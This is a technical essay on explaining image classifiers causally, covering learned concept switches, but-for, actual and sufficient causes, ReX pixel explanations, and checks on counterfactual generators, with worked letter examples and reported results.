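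The preprint shows only one of the three causal factors, and the factor with the largest effect may well mix the most strokes. Switches, like continuous factors, can have the fault of changing one letter into several others. For example, a switch can send 85% of Es to C and 5% to F. It would be useful to know how often this happens. One could count how many Ds the continuous factor changes to B and how many to C, and compare the split with the switches' transition probabilities, but Tran and colleagues report no such count.

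### Who judges the parts

Most of this evidence is pictures. Tran and colleagues named the parts themselves, without a user study, so it is unclear whether someone else would look at the same flips and also say "middle stroke".

A small study could test this by showing people a dozen flips of one switch and asking them to name the part. They would then see new letters and predict what class the classifier will return after a flip. If people choose the same name and predict the class correctly, they have learned something about the classifier from the flips. The switches for letters would probably pass this test. It is less clear whether even two people would give the same answer for "shoulder + body shape".

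Tran and colleagues recognise one risk of relying on human judgment. Each training run can produce different concepts, so a user could keep retraining until he gets a set he likes. The same risk applies to published examples, and they don't say how they chose the runs pictured in the preprint. Some runs evidently fail, because for one analysis they kept only the best four of ten to exclude failed optimisations. Anyone using the method should therefore decide beforehand how many runs to make and how to choose between them, for instance by the corrected TTE, and report the failed runs too.

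## When a flip shows a cause

Suppose for now that the decoder is perfect, so that flipping the switch for a stroke adds or removes that stroke and changes nothing else. Each flip then tests for a but-for cause, which is a factor without which the outcome would have been different, with everything else held fixed. The term comes from law, where a court may ask whether an accident would have happened but for the driver's speed.

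An image's classification as the letter E has three but-for causes: its bottom stroke, its middle stroke and its lack of a right stroke. Removing only the bottom stroke changes the classification to F, removing only the middle stroke changes it to C, and adding a right stroke changes it to B.

The test allows a missing stroke to be a cause, because it only requires a variable with more than one possible value, and "off" is a value just as "on" is. But an absent part can be a cause only if adding a part can take an image out of its class. In a monotonic classifier, extra strokes would never stop a letter from being an E, so no missing stroke could be a but-for cause of the E. The letter classifier isn't monotonic, because adding a stroke to an E makes a B.

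### Contrast classes

A flip explains why the classifier returned E rather than one particular other letter, the contrast class. The missing right stroke explains why the letter is an E rather than a B, but not why it is an E rather than an F, since an F has no right stroke either. The bracketed words in Tran and colleagues' explanations ("otherwise it would be a B") are therefore an essential part of the claim.

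A single flip can turn the E into an F, C or B, but not into an A or D. To turn an E into an A, we have to remove the bottom stroke and add a right stroke. Doing only one of these gives an F or a B. So the letter is an E and not an A because it has a bottom stroke and lacks a right stroke, and we can't find both facts with a single flip.

### When either of two strokes is enough

The but-for test fails when an outcome has a backup. Imagine a classifier with only two classes, E and the Greek capital gamma (Γ), which looks like an E without its middle and bottom strokes. Suppose it returns E if it finds either of these strokes:

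| Bottom stroke | Middle stroke | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | E |
| off | on | E |
| on | off | E |
| off | off | Γ |

The top row shows an ordinary E. If we remove only the bottom stroke, the middle stroke remains and the class is still E. The same happens if we remove only the middle stroke. Philosophers call this overdetermination. An explanation that lists only the switches that change the class when flipped alone would be empty, although the classifier uses nothing but these two strokes. Flipping both switches together changes the class to Γ, which reveals the cause.

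A classifier could easily learn this rule. In the training data, every E has both strokes and every Γ has neither, so "either stroke", "both strokes" and "the bottom stroke" all separate the two letters perfectly. This ambiguity is a particular risk for parts that usually occur together, and Tran and colleagues expect useful parts to be correlated.

Under the "either stroke" rule, adding one stroke to a Γ always changes the verdict, but removing one from an E never does. The transition graph would therefore have solid arrows from Γ to E for both switches and no dashed arrows back. If the classifier needed both strokes, the graph would have only the dashed arrows from E to Γ. A reader who sees arrows in only one direction therefore has a reason to try flipping two strokes together.

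The classifier's probabilities can also give a hint. For example, a classifier might start with a score of −2, add 4 for each stroke and convert the total into a probability with the logistic function. An E then gets a probability of 0.998 with both strokes, 0.88 with one and 0.12 with none. Removing one stroke lowers the probability even though it doesn't change the classification. This doesn't work if the probability is the same with one stroke as with two.

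With three switches, there are only seven combinations to try: three single flips, three pairs and one triple. With 20 switches, the 190 pairs are still manageable, but there are far too many larger sets to try them all. It makes sense to try the smallest sets first, because a pair may change the class when one of its members would have done so alone. For example, removing the bottom and middle strokes from an E in the six-letter classifier may well change the classification, but so does removing just one of them.

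Training may also hide overdetermination. A model needs only one switch to separate two classes, and a single switch can turn an E into a Γ only by removing both strokes. The model would then learn the two strokes as one part. The explanation "it is an E because it has this part" would be correct, but it would leave out that either stroke alone is enough.

### Actual causes

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of cause that covers cases with a backup cause. In *Explaining Image Classifiers*, Chockler and Halpern (2024) apply a later version of it to images, with the pixels and the classifier's output as variables. They call everything the causal model takes as given the context, which here is a particular image. The definition works just as well with switches in place of pixels.

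Let $X = x$ be one or more facts about the image, such as "the bottom stroke is on", and let $\varphi$ be the outcome, such as "the classifier returns E". Then $X = x$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1:** $X = x$ and $\varphi$ are both true of this image.
- **AC2:** There are other values $x'$ for $X$, and a possibly empty set $W$ of other variables, such that $\varphi$ becomes false if we set $X$ to $x'$ while holding $W$ at the values it actually has.
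- **AC3:** No smaller part of $X$ meets AC2.

If $W$ is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. For the E with a backup stroke, the bottom stroke alone meets AC1 but not AC2, because the verdict stays E even if we hold the middle stroke at its actual value, "on". The bottom and middle strokes together meet AC2, since removing both gives Γ, and AC3, since removing only one isn't enough, so the pair is the actual cause. Halpern also counts a part of a cause as a cause, and by that convention the bottom stroke was a cause of the E.

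AC3 keeps irrelevant facts out of a cause. Without it, "the bottom stroke, the middle stroke and the slant" would also be a cause, since changing all three changes the classification.

### Sufficient causes

An actual cause is something whose change would have changed the outcome. People who ask for an explanation often also want to know what was enough to produce it. Chockler and Halpern's definition of a sufficient cause has four conditions:

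- **SC1:** $X = x$ and $\varphi$ are both true of this image.
- **SC2:** At least one of the facts in $X = x$ is part of an actual cause of $\varphi$.
- **SC3:** Setting $X$ to $x$ produces $\varphi$ in every context.
- **SC4:** No smaller part of $X$ meets the other conditions.

The bottom stroke of the overdetermined E meets all four conditions for a sufficient cause. It is present, it belongs to the pair that is the actual cause, adding it to any image in the table gives an E, and it is a single fact, so it can't be made smaller. The middle stroke is a sufficient cause for the same reasons. The pair is not a sufficient cause, because it can be reduced to either stroke alone.

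The original E, with six possible letters, gives the opposite result. Each of its three facts is an actual cause, but none is sufficient alone, and only all three together guarantee an E. A bottom stroke also appears in B, C and D, and a letter with both a bottom and a middle stroke could be an E or a B.

| Classifier | Facts about the E | Actual cause? | Sufficient cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E or Γ, either stroke enough | One stroke | No, AC2 fails | Yes |
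| E or Γ, either stroke enough | Both strokes together | Yes | No, SC4 fails |
| Six letters | Any one of the three facts | Yes | No, SC3 fails |
| Six letters | All three facts together | No, AC3 fails | Yes |

Tran and colleagues' explanation of the E works so well because each clause gives a but-for cause and the whole sentence gives a sufficient one. Flipping switches one at a time tests only the but-for causes. To test sufficiency, we would set all three switches to the pattern for E in many different images and see whether the classifier always returns E.

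A sufficient cause must bring about the outcome in every context, which is a demanding condition. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with a forest and several arsonists. If one dropped match burns the forest down in some contexts but another context requires two, one match is not a sufficient cause, even where it would have been enough. Similarly, if the classifier needed both strokes for very narrow letters, the bottom stroke alone would no longer be a sufficient cause of any E.

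### Explanations for a chosen set of images

Chockler and Halpern therefore define an explanation relative to a set of contexts, $K$, which the user chooses. There are again three conditions:

- **EX1:** Setting $X$ to $x$ produces $\varphi$ in every context in $K$, and wherever $X = x$ and $\varphi$ already hold, some fact in $X = x$ is part of an actual cause.
- **EX2:** No smaller part of $X$ meets EX1.
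- **EX3:** $X = x$ and $\varphi$ are both true in at least one context in $K$.

The choice of $K$ sets the contrast class. If $K$ contains only images of E and B, "it has no right stroke" is a complete explanation, because removing the right stroke from any B gives an E. If $K$ contains E and F, the explanation is the bottom stroke. If $K$ contains E and A, it is the bottom stroke together with the lack of a right stroke, a pair we couldn't find with single flips. If $K$ contains all six letters, the explanation needs all three facts.

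Suppose $K$ contains all four rows of the truth table for the classifier with a backup. Each stroke is then an explanation by itself. If an image has both strokes, the bottom stroke is part of the pair that caused the classification, and if it has only the bottom stroke, that stroke is the whole cause.

An earlier definition, which Mothilal and colleagues proposed in 2021, gives a different answer. It requires some subset of the explanation to be an actual cause in each context, without adding other facts to complete the cause. Chockler and Halpern compare the two definitions using an election in which three people can vote and the candidate needs only one vote. One person's vote explains the win under their definition, but the earlier definition accepts only all three votes together, because when all three people vote, the candidate loses only if all three votes are removed. For the E, the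 earlier definition would give both strokes together as the only explanation. Chockler and Halpern's result seems closer to ordinary usage, but someone who hears only "because it has a bottom stroke" might expect the classification to change without that stroke.

Real images rarely satisfy EX1 perfectly, so Chockler and Halpern also define partial explanations, which they grade with two probabilities. One is the probability that setting $X$ to $x$ produces the outcome. The other is the probability, among images that have both $X = x$ and the outcome, that a fact in $X = x$ is part of an actual cause.

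The transition probabilities of Tran and colleagues already contain the information for the probability of producing the outcome. For the bottom stroke and the verdict E, it is

$$\sum_u p(u)\,w_{u,E}^{do(\gamma_{\mathrm{bottom}}=1)}$$

where $p(u)$ is the share of images in class $u$. With ideal strokes and six equally common letters, turning on the bottom stroke gives an E only for the images of E and F, so the result is $1/3$. With only E and F in the set, it is 1. The same switch can be a perfect explanation of one contrast and a poor explanation of the class as a whole.

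### Finding sufficient regions by covering the rest

Research on causal explanations has mostly used regions of pixels instead of learned switches. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe ReX, a tool they first presented in a 2024 preprint. ReX gives each pixel a variable that is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if a fixed masking colour covers it. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels from which the classifier still returns the original class when all the others are covered.

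A flip removes a part from the complete image, whereas ReX starts with a completely covered image and looks for pixels that restore the class when uncovered. For a white letter on a black background, covering pixels in black erases strokes. ReX could therefore find the bottom stroke of the overdetermined E, which no single flip would reveal. The corresponding flip is adding the stroke to a Γ. More generally, Chockler and colleagues prove that if the fully covered image has a different class, a set of pixels is an explanation exactly when keeping those pixels covered is an actual cause of the original class not appearing.

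They also prove that checking whether a given set of pixels is an explanation is co-NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast for every classifier. ReX approximates the answer in these steps:

1. Divide the image at random into four rectangles and test which combinations are enough for the original class.
2. Divide the useful rectangles again, and continue until they contain fewer than 10 pixels or further division no longer separates useful from useless parts.
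3. Repeat this from 20 different starting divisions and average the results into a ranking of the pixels.
4. Uncover pixels in the order of the ranking until the classifier returns the original class.

The share of an image that is enough for the classification depends heavily on the classifier. On photographs from ImageNet, the resulting regions covered an average of 3.3% of the image for ResNet50, a widely used classifier, and 2.9% for ConvNeXt, a newer one. For the third classifier, a vision transformer, the averages ranged from 14% to 22% depending on the dataset. Chockler and colleagues summarise their results as 3–5% of the image, which leaves out the vision transformer.

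### Overdetermination in photographs

Because sufficient regions can be small, one image can contain several. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) reported about two per image when the regions could not overlap, and about five when they could share one patch of a grid. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, extended ReX's approach to search for separate regions. Using ResNet50 on 3,923 ImageNet images, they found only one region in 333 images (8%). The other 92% had at least two regions that were each enough to produce the original class.

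That figure depends on how confident the classifier must be for a region to count as sufficient. When shown only one region, the classifier can return the original class with very low confidence, as long as every other class scores even lower. Requiring at least 90% of the confidence for the whole image lowered the share of images with two or more sufficient regions to 48%. That is still a large share, so cases like the classifier with a backup stroke also occur in practice.

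One of their photographs shows a tennis player, and ResNet50 classifies it as "racket". Two of the regions they found include part of the racket. Another contains part of the player's shorts and gives "racket" slightly more confidence, 0.25 compared with about 0.23. If we removed only the shorts, ResNet50 might still return "racket" because the racket is visible, and we could wrongly conclude that the shorts don't affect the classifier.

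But an image with two sufficient regions may still change classification when one is removed, because image classifiers aren't monotonic. Revealing more of an image can change the classification that a sufficient region gets on its own. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, found a small set of pixels that ResNet50 classified as a ladybug. Uncovering a few more pixels from the same photograph (10 according to the caption, 20 according to the text) changed the classification to a young newt. With the whole photograph visible, it was a ladybug again. So the number of sufficient regions suggests how common overdetermination is, but doesn't measure how often removing a single region leaves the classification unchanged.

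### Sufficient, necessary and complete regions

Kelly and Chockler look at removal as well. Their definitions use minimal sets of pixels, of three kinds:

- A **sufficient** set gives the original class when everything else is covered.
- A **necessary** set changes the class when we cover it and leave everything else visible.
- A **complete** set does both.

"Necessary" needs some care here. It describes a set whose removal changes the verdict, and an image can have several such sets. If we treat strokes as the pixels that we can cover, the definitions give these results for an E:

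| | E or Γ, either stroke enough | Six letters |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Bottom stroke; also middle stroke | Both strokes together |
| Necessary | Both strokes together | Bottom stroke; also middle stroke |
| Complete | Both strokes together | Both strokes together |

The complete set is the same for both classifiers. It shows which strokes matter, but not whether they are needed together or can substitute for one another. We also need the sufficient and necessary sets to learn that.

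Kelly and Chockler tested three classifiers on three collections of photographs. With ReX's ranking, sufficient sets, which contain just enough pixels to produce the class, averaged about 4% of the image. Complete sets that also gave the same confidence as the whole image took up about 53%. In one photograph, ResNet50 recognised a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6, but the sufficient set gave only 0.04. A complete set gave 0.757, more than the full image, and matching the original 0.6 took 82% of the image. Some of the extra pixels therefore lowered the classifier's confidence in "washbasin".

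Covering a complete set also shows which class the classifier picks instead, called the contrast class. The ladybug was then classified as a leaf beetle and the washbasin as a toilet seat. For a colobus monkey, the important pixels were around the muzzle, and without them ResNet50 returned guenon, another kind of monkey. "It is a colobus because of its muzzle (otherwise it would be a guenon)" has the same form as the explanations of Tran and colleagues. However, the definition of a necessary set only requires that the class change, so the user can't ask in advance for pixels that distinguish a colobus from a guenon.

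A more basic limit of masks is that covering pixels can't add a part. The table above therefore doesn't include the missing right stroke of the six-letter E, although it is one of the three causes of the classification. A switch can add the stroke with a single flip.

### Explaining why something is absent

Chockler and Halpern discuss how to explain absence, using a classifier that labels brain scans "tumor" or "no tumor". Their definitions apply to both answers, but a tumor could be anywhere in the brain, so an explanation of "no tumor" has to rule it out everywhere. They suggest either a set of healthy pixels spaced too closely for a tumor to fit between them, or an explanation that covers only the most suspicious regions, as a radiologist might give.

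They say existing tools can't explain absence, because these tools rank the pixels of the image and no ranking is obvious when every location matters equally. This describes the difficulty for tools like ReX, but it is too strong as a general claim, since Dhurandhar and colleagues had already searched for missing pixels in handwritten digits. A switch for "tumor present" would make the explanation much shorter, but only if the generative model had learned one switch for tumors in any location. With a separate switch for each location, the explanation for "no tumor" would again be a long list.

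Rare classes can also make irrelevant switches look like causes. Suppose 99% of scans contain no tumor. Setting almost any irrelevant switch to any value will then be followed by "no tumor" in about 99% of images, so the setting will look like an excellent sufficient cause. Chockler and Halpern address this by calculating the probabilities for patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumor, and by requiring values very close to 1. For switches, one could also compare the result with the share of images that had the class before the switch was set.

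### Parts that exclude each other

Flipping one switch while holding the others fixed assumes that the parts can vary separately, which they can do even if they are correlated. The bottom and middle strokes of an E nearly always occur together, but erasing one doesn't change the other. Chockler and colleagues use the same argument to defend treating pixels as independent, since covering part of a photograph breaks correlations without changing the pixels that remain visible. They warn that the assumption may fail for models said to learn causes, such as concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts and then use them to choose the class.

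Some parts can't vary independently in the world, since a sleeve, for example, can't be both long and short. If a model had a switch for each, turning on "short sleeve" in a picture of a long-sleeved coat would specify a garment with both. The classifier would still return a class, but the result wouldn't explain how it treats any real garment. Five parts that exclude each other have 32 patterns of switches, but only six are possible: one for each part and one with none.

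Turning off "long sleeve" is less of a problem, because sleeveless clothes exist. But whether long sleeves cause the classification depends on what we compare them with. Suppose the classifier returns "shirt" for sleeves of either length and "vest" for none. Then long sleeves are a but-for cause of "shirt" when compared with no sleeves, but not when compared with short sleeves. We can test the comparison with short sleeves using a paired flip, which turns "long sleeve" off and "short sleeve" on.

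One variable with three values (none, short and long) would represent sleeves better. Chockler and Halpern's definitions allow this because a variable can have any finite number of values. An explanation could then list a contrast for each alternative, such as "because the sleeves are long (with short ones it would be a t-shirt)". Tran and colleagues' binary switches can't express this directly, so their model would need several switches or would have to leave the difference to a continuous variable.

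Exclusion can also work as a mechanism, and the set $W$ in AC2 is useful in such cases. Chockler and Halpern describe two coupled pixels. Both have power, but whenever the left pixel is lit, it keeps the right one dark. The classifier returns "active" if either is lit. If we cut the power to the left pixel, the right one lights up and the classifier still returns "active", so the but-for test finds no cause. But if we hold the right pixel dark, as it actually is, and then cut the power to the left one, the classification changes. The power to the left pixel is therefore an actual cause.

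An ordinary flip already keeps all other switches at their encoded values, so it would count the left pixel as a cause even though, in the real device, turning that pixel off would not change the verdict. Both results are correct, but they have different uses. The flip shows an engineer which pixel the classifier responded to, while someone deciding whether to disconnect the left pixel needs a test in which the right pixel can change in response.

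Independence also makes sufficient causes easier to check. Chockler and Halpern prove that SC2 follows from the other three conditions if the variables don't affect each other, every combination of values can occur, the variables include everything that directly determines the verdict, and some combination changes the verdict. A user could then look for minimal sufficient parts without a separate test for actual causes. Parts that exclude each other don't meet these requirements. The switches alone don't meet them either if stroke length or slant also affects the classifier. In that case, the user has to include $\alpha$ and $\beta$ among the variables.

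### Three meanings of "because"

"It is an E because it has a bottom stroke" can answer at least three questions:

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| What changed the verdict on this image? | Flip switches in this image, alone and in combination |
| What changes verdicts on average? | Flip switches in many images and count the changes |
| What makes something an E in the world? | Study how people write and read letters |

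The averages can be wrong for every image. With the "either stroke" classifier and equal numbers of E and Γ, flipping the bottom stroke changes the classification of 50% of images, but these are all of the Γs and none of the Es. Someone who wants to know why a particular E was classified as it was should look at the flip's effect on that E, and someone who wants to predict the classifier's behavior should at least look at each class separately. The same caution applies to the average concept effects of Goyal and colleagues.

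Flips only test the classifier, so they can't show what makes an object belong to a class, however many images we use. If the classifier returns "racket" for a piece of a tennis player's shorts, the shorts are a sufficient cause of that classification, even though shorts don't make an object a racket. Similarly, if a classifier mistakes an F with a long serif for an E, "because of the stroke at the bottom" correctly explains the mistake.

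For the letters, it is easy to confuse what changes the classification with what distinguishes E from F, because the same strokes do both. This agreement is evidence that the classifier has learned something sensible, but only because we already knew how to read. A doctor who uses flips to learn which features indicate a disease has no such check, and would need evidence from patients to know whether the features that change the classification have anything to do with the disease.

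## Whether a flip in the generator measures what the classifier uses

The definitions of cause assumed a perfect decoder, which adds or removes one stroke and changes nothing else. A trained decoder only approximates this. It may lose details that the classifier relies on, change several parts at once, or draw faint patterns that affect the classifier without looking like a part. Retraining it may also give different parts. Any of these faults can make an explanation wrong, even if the classifier's output changes after the flip.

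### Reconstruction error

Because flips start from the reconstruction, they tell us about the original image only if the classifier treats the two images alike.

Tran and colleagues' decoder draws 1,024 pixels from ten values, so it can't reproduce everything, and it will probably lose unusual details first. This is a problem for understanding the classifier's mistakes. For example, the classifier may mistake an F with a long serif at the bottom for an E. If the decoder redraws it as an ordinary F, the flips explain a correct answer instead of the mistake.

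High overall agreement between the classifier's outputs for originals and reconstructions can hide frequent disagreement on the images it gets wrong. At the reported accuracy of 95.45%, the classifier gets about 45 of 1,000 test images wrong. If it gave the original and the reconstruction the same class for 960 of the 1,000, all 40 disagreements could still be among those 45 mistakes. Agreement should therefore be reported separately for the images that the classifier got wrong.

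Researchers who generate counterfactual images, which show what a picture would have looked like if some attribute had been different, have standard checks for such errors. Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, derived three of them from Pearl's axioms for counterfactuals:

- **Composition:** Setting an attribute to the value it already has should return the same image.
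- **Effectiveness:** Setting an attribute to a new value should produce an image with that value.
- **Reversibility:** Changing an attribute and then changing it back should return the original image.

For a model with switches, let $F(x, \gamma')$ be the image we get by encoding $x$, setting its switches to $\gamma'$ and decoding. If $\gamma$ is the encoder's own setting for $x$, the errors in composition and reversibility are

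$$\mathrm{Comp}(x) = \big\|x - F(x,\gamma)\big\|_1, \qquad \mathrm{Rev}(x) = \big\|x - F\big(F(x,\gamma'),\gamma\big)\big\|_1$$

*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) uses absolute pixel differences in this way. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) repeats the composition step several times, so small losses build up and are easier to see. A reversibility test should encode the flipped image again before flipping the switch back. Flipping it twice without encoding in between restores the same latent values, so it doesn't test reversibility.

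Pixel differences alone can't show whether a reconstruction error affects the classifier's output. An average error of 0.01 could mean that every pixel is off by 0.01, or that eleven bright pixels of a stroke are missing. The missing pixels are more likely to affect a classifier that relies on strokes. We should therefore also compare the classifier's probabilities for the original and the reconstruction.

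*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) accepts imperfect composition because its model doesn't need to reproduce exactly the regions that an intervention affects. That is reasonable for generating plausible pictures, but less reasonable here, because the classifier uses those regions too. The paper also points out that a model that always returns the original image gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility even though it's useless for counterfactuals, so only effectiveness would reveal the problem.

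If the classifier treats too many reconstructions differently, one could apply the change to the original image:

$$x_{\mathrm{edited}} = x + \big(\hat{x}^{\mathrm{flip}} - \hat{x}\big)$$

This would keep the serif on the F. It works best when the decoder draws the stroke exactly where it is in the original. If the decoder draws it two pixels too high, the subtraction leaves a strip of the original stroke behind.

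### Testing flips against known effects

We can measure how much all these errors matter if we know the true effect of a concept. Goyal and colleagues set up several such cases for their Causal Concept Effect, or CaCE. For a binary concept $C$ and a classifier $f$, they define it as

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\mid do(C=0)\big]$$

Here $I$ is an image and $f(I)$ is the classifier's probability for one class. If adding a dog to every picture gives an average probability of 0.8 for "bathroom", and removing it gives 0.3, the effect of the dog is 0.5. Statisticians call this the average treatment effect.

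Unlike Tran and colleagues, Goyal and colleagues start with labelled concepts. For example, each training image is labelled by whether its bar is red or green. They train a conditional VAE, which receives this label and the image's class along with the usual latent values. To flip the concept, they change its label and decode again with the same class and latent values.

Two methods estimate the concept's effect on the classifier. Decoder-only sampling draws random latent values, decodes them once with the concept and once without, and compares the classifier's outputs for the two generated images. Encode-then-flip encodes a real image, decodes it with the opposite label, and compares the classifier's output for the generated image with its output for the original.

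The coloured bars give exact answers. The network ignored colour when 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red, but it used colour to some extent when the bias was stronger.

Goyal and colleagues also used COCO-Miniplaces, a dataset that Yang and Kim introduced in 2019. Its images are photographs of scenes with a cut-out object, such as a dog, pasted onto them. Goyal and colleagues used a single object and kept its size and position fixed, so they could add or remove it exactly. The classifier had to distinguish bathrooms from showers, which they chose as the most easily confused pair of classes in the dataset. When the classes were easier to tell apart, the classifier did not use the object, so the object's true effect was zero.

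| Images | Concept present in each class | True effect | Decoder only | Encode, then flip | No intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Bars | 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| Bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
| Scenes | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Scenes | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 |
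| Scenes | 95% / 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Scenes | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

The "no intervention" column compares existing images that have the concept with existing images that lack it, and it overestimates the effect in every row. Decoder-only sampling is off by at most about 0.06. Encode-then-flip measures only about half of the effect in most of the strongly biased datasets. For the bars with the 99%/50% split, it gives 0.04 instead of 0.39, which would lead a user to think the classifier hardly uses colour.

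### Why encoding real images can hide an effect

Goyal and colleagues don't explain the low values. A possible reason is that encode-then-flip compares an original image with a generated one. For an image $x$ that has the concept, with reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and flipped image $\hat{x}^{\mathrm{flip}}$, the measured difference has two parts:

$$f(x) - f(\hat{x}^{\mathrm{flip}}) = \big[f(x) - f(\hat{x})\big] + \big[f(\hat{x}) - f(\hat{x}^{\mathrm{flip}})\big]$$

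The left bracket comes from reconstruction error and the right bracket from the flip. Tran and colleagues compare two reconstructions, so they measure only the right bracket. The value of 0.30 for the bars is therefore not a test of their procedure.

The problem could also lie in the right bracket. The encoder may store the bar's red color in the other latent values, although the label already records it. If we then change the label to green, the decoder gets conflicting information and may still draw a reddish bar. Comparing two reconstructions wouldn't fix this, but a check of effectiveness would reveal it because the bar wouldn't have turned green.

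The method of Tran and colleagues could have the same fault, which might explain their runs with high mutual information but few changes of class. They calculate mutual information using random variants, much like decoder-only sampling, while their flips use variants from real images. Repeating the flips with random variants would show whether the real variants block the change of class.

Encoding doesn't always make the estimates inaccurate, though. In Colored-MNIST, each digit has its own typical colour, with some variation between images. Goyal and colleagues made seven versions with different amounts of variation and measured the average absolute change in the ten class probabilities. This average can't exceed 0.2, because the largest possible change moves all the probability from one digit to another, which changes two of the ten values by 1 each. The true effect of colour fell from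 0.094 in the most biased version to 0.058 in the least biased, and both methods' estimates stayed within 0.005 of it.

These estimates were 8–49% closer to the truth when the generative model used a convolutional encoder than when it used a simpler one. So different generators can give different estimates for the same classifier, even with the same labelled concepts.

No exact answers exist for photographs of celebrities. Goyal and colleagues measured the effect of blond hair on a classifier that labels faces as male or female and compared their results with those from StarGAN, an image-editing network that can change hair colour. When they trained the classifier on a set in which 99% of the women and 1% of the men were blond, encode-then-flip gave 0.513 and StarGAN gave 0.523. This agreement is weaker evidence than the results for the bars. The StarGAN value also came from comparing originals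 with generated images, so the two methods could share an error.

### Diagnostic tests and planted parts

Most users don't know the true effect of a concept, so Goyal and colleagues propose two tests for them. One treats the class itself as the concept, so that flipping a 3 turns it into another digit. This should have a large effect, and on Colored-MNIST the effect was 0.152 out of a possible 0.2. The other test attaches a meaningless label to images at random. Flipping this label should have no effect, and the measured effect was 0.003.

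They say that failing a test suggests the estimates are badly wrong, but passing doesn't prove them right. The test with the meaningless label can't catch an effect that is too small, like the 0.04 for the bars, because a decoder that ignored every label would pass it perfectly. They report both tests only for Colored-MNIST, where the estimates were already good. It would be more interesting to see whether the encode-then-flip version for the bars fails the test with the class.

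Switches that a model learns without labels need a slightly different test, because nobody knows in advance what they will represent. One could add a small white square to the corner of 99% of the Es and 1% of the Fs, train the letter classifier on them, and then erase the square from the pixels to measure its true effect. If the classifier uses the square, the model should learn a switch for it, and flipping that switch should have about the same effect as erasing the square. This would test the encoder, the decoder and the training objective together.

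### Flips that change other parts

Goyal and colleagues warn that a conditional VAE can confuse concepts that occur together, for example by drawing cars when asked only for bicycles. The risk is greater for switches learned without labels for the parts. The clothing switch for "shoulder + body shape" visibly combines two concepts. A less visible fault would be a switch that removes the bottom stroke of an E and also makes the letter slightly narrower. If the classifier responded only to the width, the explanation would be based on the wrong feature.

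Leemann and colleagues show why such mixtures matter. ResNet50 classified a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern, and a concept for darkness helped explain the error, because most jack-o'-lanterns in the data had dark backgrounds. If a single concept had covered both darkness and round glowing shapes, an engineer couldn't have known whether to collect more pictures of lanterns in daylight or of lights.

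More powerful generators have the problem too. Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance*, studied diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise. Users often strengthen the requested attributes with a technique called classifier-free guidance, which in effect samples from

$$p^{\omega}(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^{\omega}$$

where $c$ contains all the requested attributes and $\omega$ sets the strength. Suppose we want to add a smile to a young person's face. The attributes are then "smiling", which should change, and "young", which should stay as it is. Of two equally plausible smiling faces, one looks young with a probability of 0.9 and the other with a probability of 0.6. At $\omega = 1$, the model favours the younger-looking face by a factor of 1.5. At $\omega = 3$, the factor is $1.5^3 \approx 3.4$. Strengthening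 the smile therefore also makes the person look younger. Xia and colleagues call this attribute amplification.

Their solution is to give each group of attributes its own strength:

$$p^{\omega}(x \mid c) \propto p(x)\prod_{m} p\big(c^{(m)} \mid x\big)^{\omega_m}$$

In the example, the smile could have a strength of 3 and age a strength of 1. They report that this reduces unwanted changes in natural and medical images. But the user has to know the attributes and how they affect each other, and the formula assumes the groups are independent once the image is known. The VAE of Tran and colleagues doesn't use guidance, so it can't have this particular fault. The remedy also wouldn't suit switches whose meaning is unknown.

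The method for detecting such changes is easier to reuse. To measure effectiveness, *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* trains a separate predictor for each attribute on real images. *High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) calls such predictors "pseudo-oracles" because they stand in for a judge who knows the right answer. After a flip, only the output of the predictor for the flipped attribute should change. For the letters, someone could mark the strokes in a few hundred images, train a small predictor for each stroke, and also measure width and slant.

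An easier check, which needs no labels, is to encode the flipped image again and see whether only the flipped switch has changed. If the flip removes the bottom stroke from an E with switches $(1,0,1)$, the encoder should return $(0,0,1)$ with the same slant and width. A failure would be stronger evidence than a success, because the encoder and decoder were trained together and could share a code that doesn't match what people see.

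If a flip changes several things, we can test them separately. In the flipped E, we can keep the changes where the bottom stroke was and restore all the other pixels from the reconstruction. If the classifier still returns F, removing the stroke was enough to change the classification.

### Errors in labelled concepts

Labels help with this problem but don't remove it. In *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) found that 112 of 312 labelled concepts in a collection of bird photographs could be predicted more accurately from the image than from the bird's species. This could be noise, or something unrelated to the species, such as the lighting, could have affected both the image and the label for a bird's colour.

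The correction replaces each image's label for a concept with the value expected for the image's class, then trains the model to predict that value from the image. The effect of lighting on the labels averages out if lighting is independent of species. In artificial data, the correction brought the estimated concepts closer to the true ones, whereas collecting more data without it didn't remove the bias.

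The condition is strong. Water birds usually appear in front of water, so their background depends on their class, and averaging within the class wouldn't remove its influence. The correction also discards the differences between individual birds' training labels, which a flip in a single image is supposed to explain. It therefore suits explanations of whole classes better than explanations of single images.

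### Whether the decoder learns adversarial patterns

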